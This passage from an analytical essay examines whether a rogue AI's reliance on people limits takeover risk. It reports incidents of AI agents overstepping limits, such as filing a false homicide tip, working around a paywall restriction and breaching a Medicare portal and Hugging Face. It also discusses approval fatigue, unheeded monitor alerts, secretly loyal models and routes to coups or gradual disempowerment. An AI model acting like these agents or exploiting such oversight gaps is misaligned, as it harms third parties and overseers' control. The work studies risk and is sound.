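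The second case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and no one forwarded it to the police (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Officers knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

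The police department replied that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic said it was changing its training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company considers their real-world impact minimal. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

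In both cases, the agents used means that nobody had approved to pursue tasks that people had given them. They were not acting on goals of their own, and neither case shows a plan to gain power. Anthropic calls most of its cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic also examined more serious incidents, in which Claude attacked real systems during hacking exercises, and found that the models kept to the exercise, worked alone and did not hide what they had done. But Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the target was real.

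The Australian agency and the Philadelphia police both learned what had happened from the company whose AI had done it, almost three months later. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while looking back through billions of evaluation and training runs. It could do this because the agent had run on OpenAI's systems. The company would have no such records for a copy running on stolen servers. Nobody else may have noticed because the agents did so little visible damage. A bid for power that broke something would be more obvious, but an AI that was quietly collecting access would try to do just as little visible damage as these agents did.

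### What good security can stop

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on defence against hackers, reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It concluded that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, but their agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human hackers, and could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools may be stealthier.

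This is the best recent evidence that ordinary locks still work against AI, but a lock that can stop an attack has to be in place. Richard Horne, the agency's head, had said three weeks earlier that organizations had tolerated such weaknesses for far too long, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). A thorough search makes small lapses more dangerous. If an organization has 500 possible entry points and secures each one with 99.9% reliability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is open is

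$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

A human burglar might never try the open one, but an agent that tests all 500 will find it.

The finding also describes attackers who mostly used cheap open models or resold access to other companies' models, and a rogue AI might be more capable than those. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published only a week later, warned that the progress of the most advanced models changes the risk for every organization. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two of those models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaws. Good practice deals with known weaknesses, so it is less of a limit on a system that can discover new ones.

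### Why people stop checking

Access controls do little to stop an agent that already has access, so institutions usually have a person approve its important actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that repeated approving makes people worse at it, because agents ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. The material they would need to read is also long and technical, and it arrives faster than they can follow. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents, for example, often treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

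This is harder when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and an overseer handles 100 a day, she will meet a harmful one about once in 100 working days. By then she will have approved thousands of harmless requests in a row and learned from them to see careful reading as a waste of time.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators have to take over when an automatic system fails, but the better the system works, the less practice they get. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents, and warn that careless approvals could feed back into training and make later agents harder to supervise. They draw much of their evidence from other kinds of automation, and do not measure how many harmful actions tired overseers have let through.

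An automatic monitor does not get tired, so institutions could use one to pick out the few requests that deserve a person's attention, but someone still has to respond properly to what it finds. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during a test. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. People with the authority to stop the agents looked at the evidence and decided that they did not need to stop the test. Weeks later, the company's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen an agent use the message board a month before the alert.

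### An off switch that costs too much

Stopping a test is cheap compared with stopping a system that a hospital or a bank relies on every hour. Suppose an institution thinks there is a probability $p$ that its AI is dangerous, that leaving a dangerous AI running would cost it $L$, and that shutting the AI down would cost $K$. Shutdown is worthwhile only if $pL > K$, or

$$p > \frac{K}{L}.$$

With $L = 1{,}000$ and $K = 10$, the institution has reason to shut the AI down once it thinks the probability of danger is just over 1%. If it comes to rely on the AI until $K$ reaches 500, it should wait until it thinks the danger is more likely than not. The switch still works equally well, but the institution now needs far more evidence before it has a reason to use it. Small abuses may never supply that reason. If each one does 20 units of damage, none of them justifies a shutdown that does 500 units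 of harm, although 50 of them do as much damage as a disaster that would justify it.

Ordinary software already shows how large $K$ can be. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that handles payments and approvals for much of American medicine, and its owner disconnected the systems to contain the damage. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74% of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, including delays to necessary treatment. The company could switch its systems off, but much of the harm fell on hospitals and patients. A bank that relied on AI to detect fraud would face a similar choice, because without the AI it would have to stop payments or let them through unchecked.

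In June 2017 a cyberattack wiped out the computers of Maersk, one of the world's largest shipping companies. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that volumes fell by only about 20% during the ten days it took to rebuild the network, because staff did the work by hand. The attack still cost up to $300 million. A company that had handed its planning to AI years earlier might no longer have staff who know how to move containers without computers.

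The model can include this as $K = cT$, where $c$ is the loss for each day without the AI and $T$ is the number of days until people or another system can take over. If $c$ is 10, a firm that can switch back in two days loses 20, and one that needs 50 days to hire and train people loses 500. $T$ is likely to grow as skills fade. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, a clinic that turned it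 off would get worse results than it had before introducing it.

People and the AI then depend on each other. People who would suffer badly without the AI have a reason to supply the technicians, electricity and spare parts it needs, even if they have begun to distrust it.

An institution that suspects a single model can replace it with another. $K$ is then only the cost of changing suppliers, which competition should keep low. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o despite its users' protests partly because it had newer models ready. Switching doesn't help if the alternatives share the same fault, for instance because one developer trained them all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises a related worry that failures may hit many essential institutions at once if they depend on shared models.

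Societies also accept great hardship when they believe a danger is real. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, shops and borders to slow a virus, a response few people would have thought possible a few months earlier. But they did so when hospitals were filling up. A government that had to shut down its hospitals' AI would probably be acting on disputed evidence about what the system might do later, and the first deaths voters saw might come from the shutdown.

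### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

An institution that still employs people to carry out its orders is also protected by their ability to refuse. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with several thousand troops. Senior civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money without an authorized signature, and a general strike brought the country to a halt. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in the Soviet Union controlled the army and the secret police, but elite units did not storm the parliament building where opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

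Refusal is not a reliable protection. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts, almost exactly half of which succeeded. The count can't include coups that plotters never attempted because they doubted the army would follow, so it understates how often the possibility of refusal prevents coups.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that this possibility limits every ruler. In *On Violence* (1970), she distinguished power, which comes from people acting together, from violence, which relies on tools. She argued that no government had ever ruled by violence alone, because even a dictator who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She made an exception for robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might let "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he liked.

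Arendt also held that violence can destroy power but cannot create it. Robot soldiers could clear a square, but they could not get anyone to run a power station, so a ruler who had only soldiers would still need the cooperation of workers. That need shrinks as other machines take over the work. Officials and clerks can also stop a ruler by refusing to work. Kapp's soldiers obeyed him, but he failed because he lacked officials and clerks. A computer can do their work, so AI could remove the kind of refusal that stopped Kapp long before anyone builds a dependable robot infantryman.

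### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, developed Arendt's exception in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that very capable AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy in three ways. A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone at an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, pass every security test, and act on that loyalty after the army has deployed them. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might oppose them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also treats takeover by the humans who control superintelligent AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.

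These plots have human leaders, but two of the plots are also relevant to a rogue AI. A misaligned model that behaves well in testing and badly after deployment would be in the same position as a secretly loyal one, but no plotter would have to put it there. And a leader who uses AI to replace everyone who could refuse him becomes the only human check on it, so if he has misjudged whom it serves, nobody else can stop it.

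Replacing people with copies of one model also changes the arithmetic of refusal. Suppose a coup needs 50 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

If 50 copies of the same model do the work and all respond alike, the chance of at least one refusal stays at 5%. A single refusal seldom stops a coup, though it can warn other people and encourage them to refuse too. Uniformity could also help, because a model that reliably rejected unlawful orders would reject them in all 50 offices, which is more than anyone can expect of human officials. But this depends on the model's alignment, so it gives little protection against misaligned systems.

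A stronger objection is that rulers and armies have their own reasons to be careful. Leaders who fear coups have often divided their forces into rival units that watch each other, and they could buy AI from rival suppliers for the same purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly recommend using several independent providers for critical systems. A general also has little reason to want weapons that a supplier or a hacker could turn against him. In a war or an arms race, though, the side that waits for human approval may lose to the side that does not, so leaders would have to weigh the risk of a coup against the risk of defeat.

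Officials who keep their jobs can also lose their veto if decisions come too fast for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade while people think and meet at the same speed as before. It compares this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even without such acceleration, nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the Australian prime minister's office hearing of the breach. An institution can protect itself by making some decisions wait, much as the compulsory authorizations in Luuk's model reduce the lead of the cleverest agents. Waiting works for decisions about a new weapon or a change to the constitution, but it is hard to apply to an attack that is already under way.

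### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control without a coup, a war or any AI that plans to take over. It notes that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition penalizes companies and countries that keep relying on humans, and the practical reason to serve people weakens.

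The effects could reinforce each other. People who earn less have less to spend and less to offer a politician, while companies that employ hardly anyone can lobby for laws that suit them. AI systems that write the news and keep people company may also change what people want from their government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues compare the result with states that get their money from oil and can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue. In an invented example, a general strike threatens 80% of a government's revenue if taxes on people's work supply 80% of it, but only 10% if they supply 10%. In the second case, AI may also be doing most of the work that a strike would once have stopped.

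A misaligned AI would gain a great deal if institutions lost the ability to refuse it. La Boétie advised a tyrant's subjects to stop serving him, which assumes that he needs their service. An AI that wanted power could wait for competition to weaken the threat of refusal, without having to persuade, hire or frighten anyone.

The argument may exaggerate how far people's treatment depends on their usefulness. Children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities do little paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them. But they have relatives who work, and many can vote, so their example is less reassuring if almost everyone ends up in the same position. The comparison with oil states is also mixed evidence. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. This suggests the outcome depends on the institutions people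 build before AI takes over most work.

People might also keep their influence by owning the AI systems. Shareholders and voters with aligned AI advisers could learn what was happening and act on it, which is a serious objection to the claim that humanity could gradually become powerless even if AI behaved well. But a company that understood the danger would still lose business if it alone went back to human staff, so owners of different companies would have to act together. Misaligned advisers might also not explain the danger to them.

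The hardest claim to establish is that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that growing dependence on AI could slowly reduce human agency, but argue that delegation alone is not a loss of control. People may still have the right to decide, an alternative to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it. They can keep the legal right to decide after losing the means to use it. For example, a hospital may have the right to stop using AI to read scans, but it can't readily do so if its last radiologist retired ten years ago.

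## Whether a dependent AI would hold back, and what it could still destroy

A rogue AI that gained power while it still needed people would have a selfish reason to keep some of them alive and working. Economists have studied this incentive in human rulers, and their work gives some idea of how much it would protect people.

### The bandit who stays

In the 1920s warlords ruled much of China. They taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to the bandits he fought, who plundered a place and moved on. The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A *roving bandit* takes everything, because the next bandit would take anything he left. His victims then stop producing things worth stealing. A *stationary bandit* robs the same people year after year, so he does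 better by taking only part of what they make. He also gains from keeping other thieves away, and from any public works that raise his tax receipts by more than they cost.

Olson calls this stake in other people's output an *encompassing interest*. He compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, not to a wolf. The comparison is consistent with a lot of harm, since ranchers usually raise cattle for slaughter.

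Suppose a ruler takes a share $t$ of everything people make, and output falls in proportion, from 1 with no tax to $1-t$. His revenue is

$$R(t) = t(1-t).$$

The ruler's revenue is highest at $t = 1/2$, where the slope $1-2t$ is zero. At that rate, output falls to one half, and the ruler and his subjects get a quarter each. A 90% tax would bring in only 0.09. A self-interested ruler therefore stops well short of taking everything, but he leaves his subjects with a quarter of what they would have had without him.

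The restraint also depends on how long the ruler expects to last. If he thinks only about the next year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax he could collect on it that year. A ruler with no interest in the future behaves like a roving bandit. Olson suggests this is why subjects who shout "long live the king" may mean it.

### Four cases for a superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first posted in November 2025, Henry Thompson (2026) applies Olson's reasoning to AI. He imagines a superintelligent system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for paperclips. He then puts people in a weaker position in each of four cases.

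In the first case, people can still punish the AI. It would most like to steal the zinc unpunished, but it would rather buy the zinc than steal it and be punished. The threat of punishment works only if punishing the AI would harm people less than the theft does. The AI can therefore get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing, much as a hospital may tolerate small abuses by a system it can't run without.

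In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other areas. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so the local AI has a reason to take only part of their zinc. This protection seems fragile, because mines can't be moved and an AI that controls an area may be able to stop people leaving it. Thompson accepts that people can't escape this way if the AIs collude.

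The third case is Olson's stationary bandit, a single AI with no serious rival. Let $S$ be what it gets by taking everything now, $T$ what it gets each year from a moderate tax, and $s$ what it could take each year after people had lost their reason to produce. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a gain next year compared with the same gain today. Taxing for ever is worth $T/(1-\delta)$, and taking everything is worth $S + \delta s/(1-\delta)$, so the AI prefers to tax if

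$$\delta \geq \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

In the tax example, people who expect to lose half of their output produce 0.5. The AI can take 0.25 every year or seize the whole 0.5 once. If seizing it would reduce later takings to 0.05 a year, the AI prefers to tax if $\delta$ is at least 0.56. If it could also seize machines and stores worth 1.5, the threshold would rise to 0.90.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it doesn't age, but patience is of little use to a ruler who is about to lose power. If an AI values next year 0.99 times as much as this year but has a 50% chance each year of losing control, its effective $\delta$ is about 0.5, which is below both thresholds. A rogue AI that expects a newer system to replace it could be in that position.

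In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no long-term stake in people. Thompson borrows his answer from the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so people can choose to produce only enough to live on until it pays them in advance for more. Suppose the trade is worth 10 to the AI, and looking elsewhere is worth 6. The AI will pay in advance if the wait for delivery reduces the value of the trade by no more than 40%.

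This case is the weakest of the four because Thompson treats humanity as a single player. In the same 1993 article, Olson explains that large populations rarely act together because a person who makes a sacrifice for the group bears all of the loss and gets perhaps a millionth of the benefit. An AI could offer each miner slightly more than a subsistence income. It could also threaten miners who refused to work, an option the model does not include.

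Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, people can't escape it, and the AI is impatient. He therefore warns against deliberately building short-sighted AIs, which some safety researchers favour because they may have less reason to seek power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also care less about taking over and be more willing to make deals with people. Both could be right, since short-sightedness might make a takeover less likely but more brutal if it happened.

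Thompson also suggests that an AI might commit to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, to encourage people to produce more. But no court could enforce this promise, just as none could enforce the assurances behind the AI's threats. Olson thinks the promises of human autocrats are never fully credible for the same reason.

In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects more broadly that much of Olson's theory assumes a ruler who behaves like a profit-maximizing business. He points to Stalin and Mao as real stationary bandits. Both men's farm policies led to famines that killed millions of the people whose grain they wanted. An AI might understand farming better than Mao did, but it might also put other goals ahead of output.

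### When machines replace human output

Even a patient AI that cares only about output has a reason to spare people only while they bring in more than they cost. Suppose their untaxed output is worth $H$ a year to the AI. Guarding them, and giving up the land and energy they use, costs it $k$. At the best tax rate, its net gain is $H/4 - k$. With $k = 5$, this gives:

| Value of untaxed human output | AI's revenue at a tax of one half | Gain after costs |
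|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 |
| 40 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

People could work as hard as ever and still move down the table, because their output loses value when machines can make the same things more cheaply. In this example, people become a burden once their output has lost more than four-fifths of its value, which could happen before machines do every job. Olson describes a human precedent in hunter-gatherer bands, which had little or no reason to keep slaves because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to be worth guarding.

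Patience protects people in Thompson's third case, but here it makes an AI more likely to replace them. Suppose a robot workforce would cost 100 to build and would bring in 10 a year more than human workers do, starting next year. The extra income is worth $10\delta/(1-\delta)$. This comes to 40 for an AI with a $\delta$ of 0.8, which would keep the people, and 190 for a more patient one with a $\delta$ of 0.95, which would build the robots. The AI might not have to pay for the robots. RAND warns that a single software update could put millions of robots sold for ordinary purposes under a hostile AI's control.

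The first of Thompson's two replies is comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better than people at everything, its computing time might be better spent on hard problems, which would leave routine work to people. This is a good reason to expect some human work to remain useful, but it doesn't guarantee that wages will cover the workers' food and land. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

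Thompson's other reply concerns a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people make but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, and that they would be willing to pay more to avoid greater harm. But they would need to own something the AI wanted and could not simply take.

Greenblatt expects that an AI with complete power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of building industry across the planet. But he thinks a very slight preference for human survival might be enough to save people, even if the AI didn't need their work, because keeping them alive would probably delay that industry by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. He puts the chance of such a preference at about 85%, while a commenter who shares much of his reasoning would go no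 higher than 10–15%. Neither has data to settle the matter. Overall, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

### Keeping workers without sparing everyone

An AI could value people's output without valuing their freedom. Thompson accepts that his AI might enslave people, but argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education if this raised the value of what it could extract over time. Slave-owners did not always reason that way. In Saint-Domingue, the French sugar colony that became Haiti, planters worked enslaved Africans so hard that deaths outnumbered births, and bought replacements from slave ships. An AI with a steady supply of new robots could likewise choose to work people to death and replace them.

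A ruler who needs a country's labour can still kill some of its people. *Yes, RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, uses the Netherlands to show how few people a conqueror may have to kill to make a country surrender. German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and the country of nine million surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, but the ratio exaggerates the effect of the bombing, because a German army had already invaded. The occupiers then left most Dutch officials in their posts and relied on Dutch farms and factories, but they still deported and murdered about 100,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews.

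Even 80 million workers, a high reading of Cotra's "tens of millions", would be about 1% of humanity. An AI would have to keep many more people than that alive, because workers need farmers and doctors, and few would go on working for a machine that had killed their families. But the total could still be far below eight billion.

### Easier to break than to run

Ruling takes continuous cooperation, while destruction may take a single act. Suppose a city's electricity depends on 20 steps, all of which have to work, and an AI has a 10% chance of gaining control of each one, independently of the others. Its chance of controlling at least one, and so being able to cut the power, is

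$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

The AI's chance of controlling all 20 steps, which it would need to run the power supply without people, is $0.1^{20}$, or practically zero. Even with a 90% chance at each step, it would control all of them only 12% of the time. Real power supplies are harder to stop than this because they have spare parts and alternative routes. But in scenarios like the one in a RAND exercise, where AI controls robots, drones, water and power, an AI might be able to shut these systems down long before it could keep them running without people.

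An AI that depends on people could still have a reason not to destroy them. Let $G$ be what it gains from a destructive act, $V$ the value it places on its own future, and $w$ the chance that the act would end that future, for instance by killing the crews who keep its power on. The AI has a selfish reason to hold back only if

$$wV > G.$$

Some AIs may place little value on their own future. Staying in operation helps with many goals, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it isn't always useful, for example when the task is finished or another system can carry on with it. An AI that cared only about a result due on Friday would lose nothing by its own standards if the power failed on Saturday.

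An AI could also misjudge $w$. If its future is worth 100 to it and the act has a 90% chance of ending that future, it should hold back unless it gains more than 90. If it wrongly believes the chance is 10%, it will act for any gain above 10. The agents in the AI Village relied on a mailing list they had made up, and a system with the same fault might rely on robots that didn't work or fuel that didn't exist. This mistake would eventually destroy the AI, but only after it had harmed its victims.

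Other systems might cause harm while pursuing a narrow task, without ever making the comparison. Sienicki and Sienicki call a scoring rule defective if at least one of its highest-scoring plans is one people would find unacceptable. For example, if an AI that allocates electricity during a shortage is scored only on keeping costs down, one of its highest-scoring plans may be to cut off a hospital. The AI could choose that plan without being hostile or wanting power. The agents that broke into the Medicare portal and filed a false murder tip were also pursuing tasks people had given them, and they did little damage partly because nothing vital depended on what they touched.

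Dependence can raise the death toll. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people in a takeover, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing them. Failed attempts could kill many people too. He also thinks dependence could lower the toll, because an AI might spare people to keep its human allies for a while.

### Extinction, mass death and disruption

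How much protection people get from an AI's dependence on them varies with the size of the disaster:

| Outcome | What has to happen | Does the AI have to keep running afterwards? | Could it happen by accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody survives anywhere, even in isolated communities | Yes, to reach the survivors | Not in the scenarios RAND studied |
| Mass death | A war, disease or famine kills many people before others can stop it | No | Yes |
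| Severe disruption | Essential services fail over a wide area for longer than the backups last | No | Yes |

Vermeer's team at RAND tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer reports in Scientific American that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

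The team could not rule out extinction by disease, but a few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover, and many communities would isolate themselves. Industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could cause extreme heating, but an AI would have to organize their production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitoring. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that extinction is not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone is trying to cause it.

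This is good evidence that extinction would be hard to cause today, but it covers only three methods. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to them. Greenblatt's industrial expansion is an exception to the finding about intent, since it could kill everyone without anyone aiming at extinction. That expansion would require an AI that had already taken power and could manage without human workers.

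Causing mass death would be much easier. Vermeer himself calls a nuclear war started by AI cataclysmic. The Observatory notes that the full RAND report sees a serious risk of an AI starting such a war, either by deceiving the people with authority to launch or by gaining control of nuclear systems without permission. The AI might need to deceive only a few people. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether a satellite warning of American missiles was real, and he correctly judged it to be false.

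Biological attacks have a stronger practical limit. RAND expects that an AI would need human help or capable robots to carry one out. But it might need only a few helpers, and the need for skill may be a weaker barrier than many experts assume. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments have relied too heavily on the assumption that such work requires tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge probably matters more to a chip factory, which has to produce reliable chips for years, than to an attacker, who may need to succeed only once.

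An AI does not have to be rogue to be dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) warns that AI worsens existing dangers from cyberattacks and from the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In many such cases a person chooses the goal and does the physical work, so the AI does not need a body.

Severe disruption can happen without hostile intent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital treatment around the world. Sienicki and Sienicki call this a common-mode failure, in which one weakness affects many services at once, and distinguish it from a failure that spreads from one service to the next. The two can combine, as when a power cut stops the communications that repair crews need. During the CrowdStrike outage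 the power stayed on and technicians could repair the machines by hand, which kept the damage far short of a collapse.

According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This is reassuring about takeover, but an AI could cause a disaster in a single step without most of those abilities.

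Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent. If $p$ is the probability that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, and $Q$ is the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control, the risk of a permanent disaster by this route is

$$p(1-Q).$$

With invented values of 10% for $p$ and 95% for $Q$, the risk is 0.5%. The same values give a 9.5% chance of a catastrophe from which humanity eventually recovers, but which could still kill an enormous number of people. Gradual loss of control without a catastrophe would add to the total.

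The RAND report warns that a small population that survived a catastrophe would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the catastrophe could still lead to extinction later, without further action by the AI. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases. These measures would reduce the damage even from an AI that did not know, or did not care, that it needed people.

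## Whether dependence on people justifies a less alarming threat model

If a rogue AI's dependence on people lasts, governments can prepare for such systems much as they prepare for organized crime or industrial accidents, by limiting the damage and learning from each failure. If the dependence is weak or temporary, one mistake may leave nobody able to learn from it. Dependence on people also limits some of the ways an AI could gain power more than others.

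| | Fast unilateral takeover | Takeover through people | Slow loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months after a jump in capability | Months to years | Years to decades |
| Human help needed | None at the decisive stage | A few insiders to seize a company or a weapon, millions of workers to rule | Nearly everyone, through ordinary decisions to use AI |
| Warning signs | Few, because the AI behaves well until it strikes | Strange jobs and payments, threats, leaders who rely on a single AI adviser | Many, but most look like progress: smaller staffs, lost skills, systems too costly to switch off |
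| Worst outcome | Extinction, if the AI can run without people | Permanent rule over people who still do the work, or mass death if an attempt goes wrong | Permanent loss of control, with people alive but unable to reverse it |

AI's dependence on people makes a fast takeover much less likely today, because no AI has the robots and crews it would need to win alone and keep running. It makes less difference to the risk of a takeover carried out through people, since an AI may need only a few of them, and most need not know who they are helping. It offers little protection against people slowly losing influence, because that is how the dependence ends.

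A gradual takeover can also make a sudden one easier. Companies might spend 15 years putting AI in charge of factories and power stations for good commercial reasons, and a misaligned system could then take over in a day. A fast takeover might therefore be easy in 2041 even if it is implausible in 2026.

### Multiplying the steps

Sceptics can point out that a takeover has many steps, each of which could fail. An AI working through people might have to hide its aims, get money and computers, recruit helpers, keep them quiet and defeat attempts to stop it. If each of these five steps independently had a 50% chance of success, the AI would have about a 3% chance of completing them all.

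But the AI may have more than one route. With $n$ independent routes of $k$ steps each, and a chance $p$ of success at each step, the chance that at least one route works is

$$1-(1-p^k)^n.$$

| Chance of success at each step | One route of five steps | At least one of three such routes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 9% |
| 80% | 33% | 70% |

Two people who disagree moderately about how hard a typical step is can reach almost opposite conclusions about how likely an AI takeover is. The number of steps is weak evidence against takeover unless someone can also show that the steps are hard.

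In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a well-known estimate of the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out its six steps: by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; people have strong incentives to build them; aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive; some misaligned ones seek power over people; they end up disempowering all of humanity; and this is a catastrophe. Carlsmith's guesses for the steps ranged from 40% to 95% and multiplied to about 5%, though he later raised the total to more than 10%. Dependence on people bears mostly on the fifth step, which he put at 40%, and evidence that halved that guess would halve the total.

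Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones had already happened. This matters because the steps of a takeover are unlikely to be independent. An AI clever enough to hide its aims is probably also good at recruiting people. Suppose a future AI is equally likely to be very capable, with an 80% chance of success at every step, or much weaker, with a 20% chance. The average chance per step is 50%. If the steps were independent and each had a 50% chance, the AI would have a 3% chance of completing one five-step route and a 9% chance of completing at least one of three. With the uncertainty about its capability, those chances are 16% and 35%. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the AI is very capable.

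Defences can affect every route too. If all three routes begin with getting past the developer's monitoring, and the AI has a 50% chance at every step, it succeeds 8.8% of the time. If better monitoring cuts the chance at that shared step to 10%, the total falls to 1.8%. The same improvement at a step that only one route uses lowers the total only to 6.6%. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that people can infer little about the overall risk from blocking one pathway until someone has examined the alternatives and the weaknesses they share.

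### Is dependence a survival story?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) start with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They then ask what could make either premise false. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes this as a reversal of the usual debate, in which people assume that humanity survives and ask what might go wrong.

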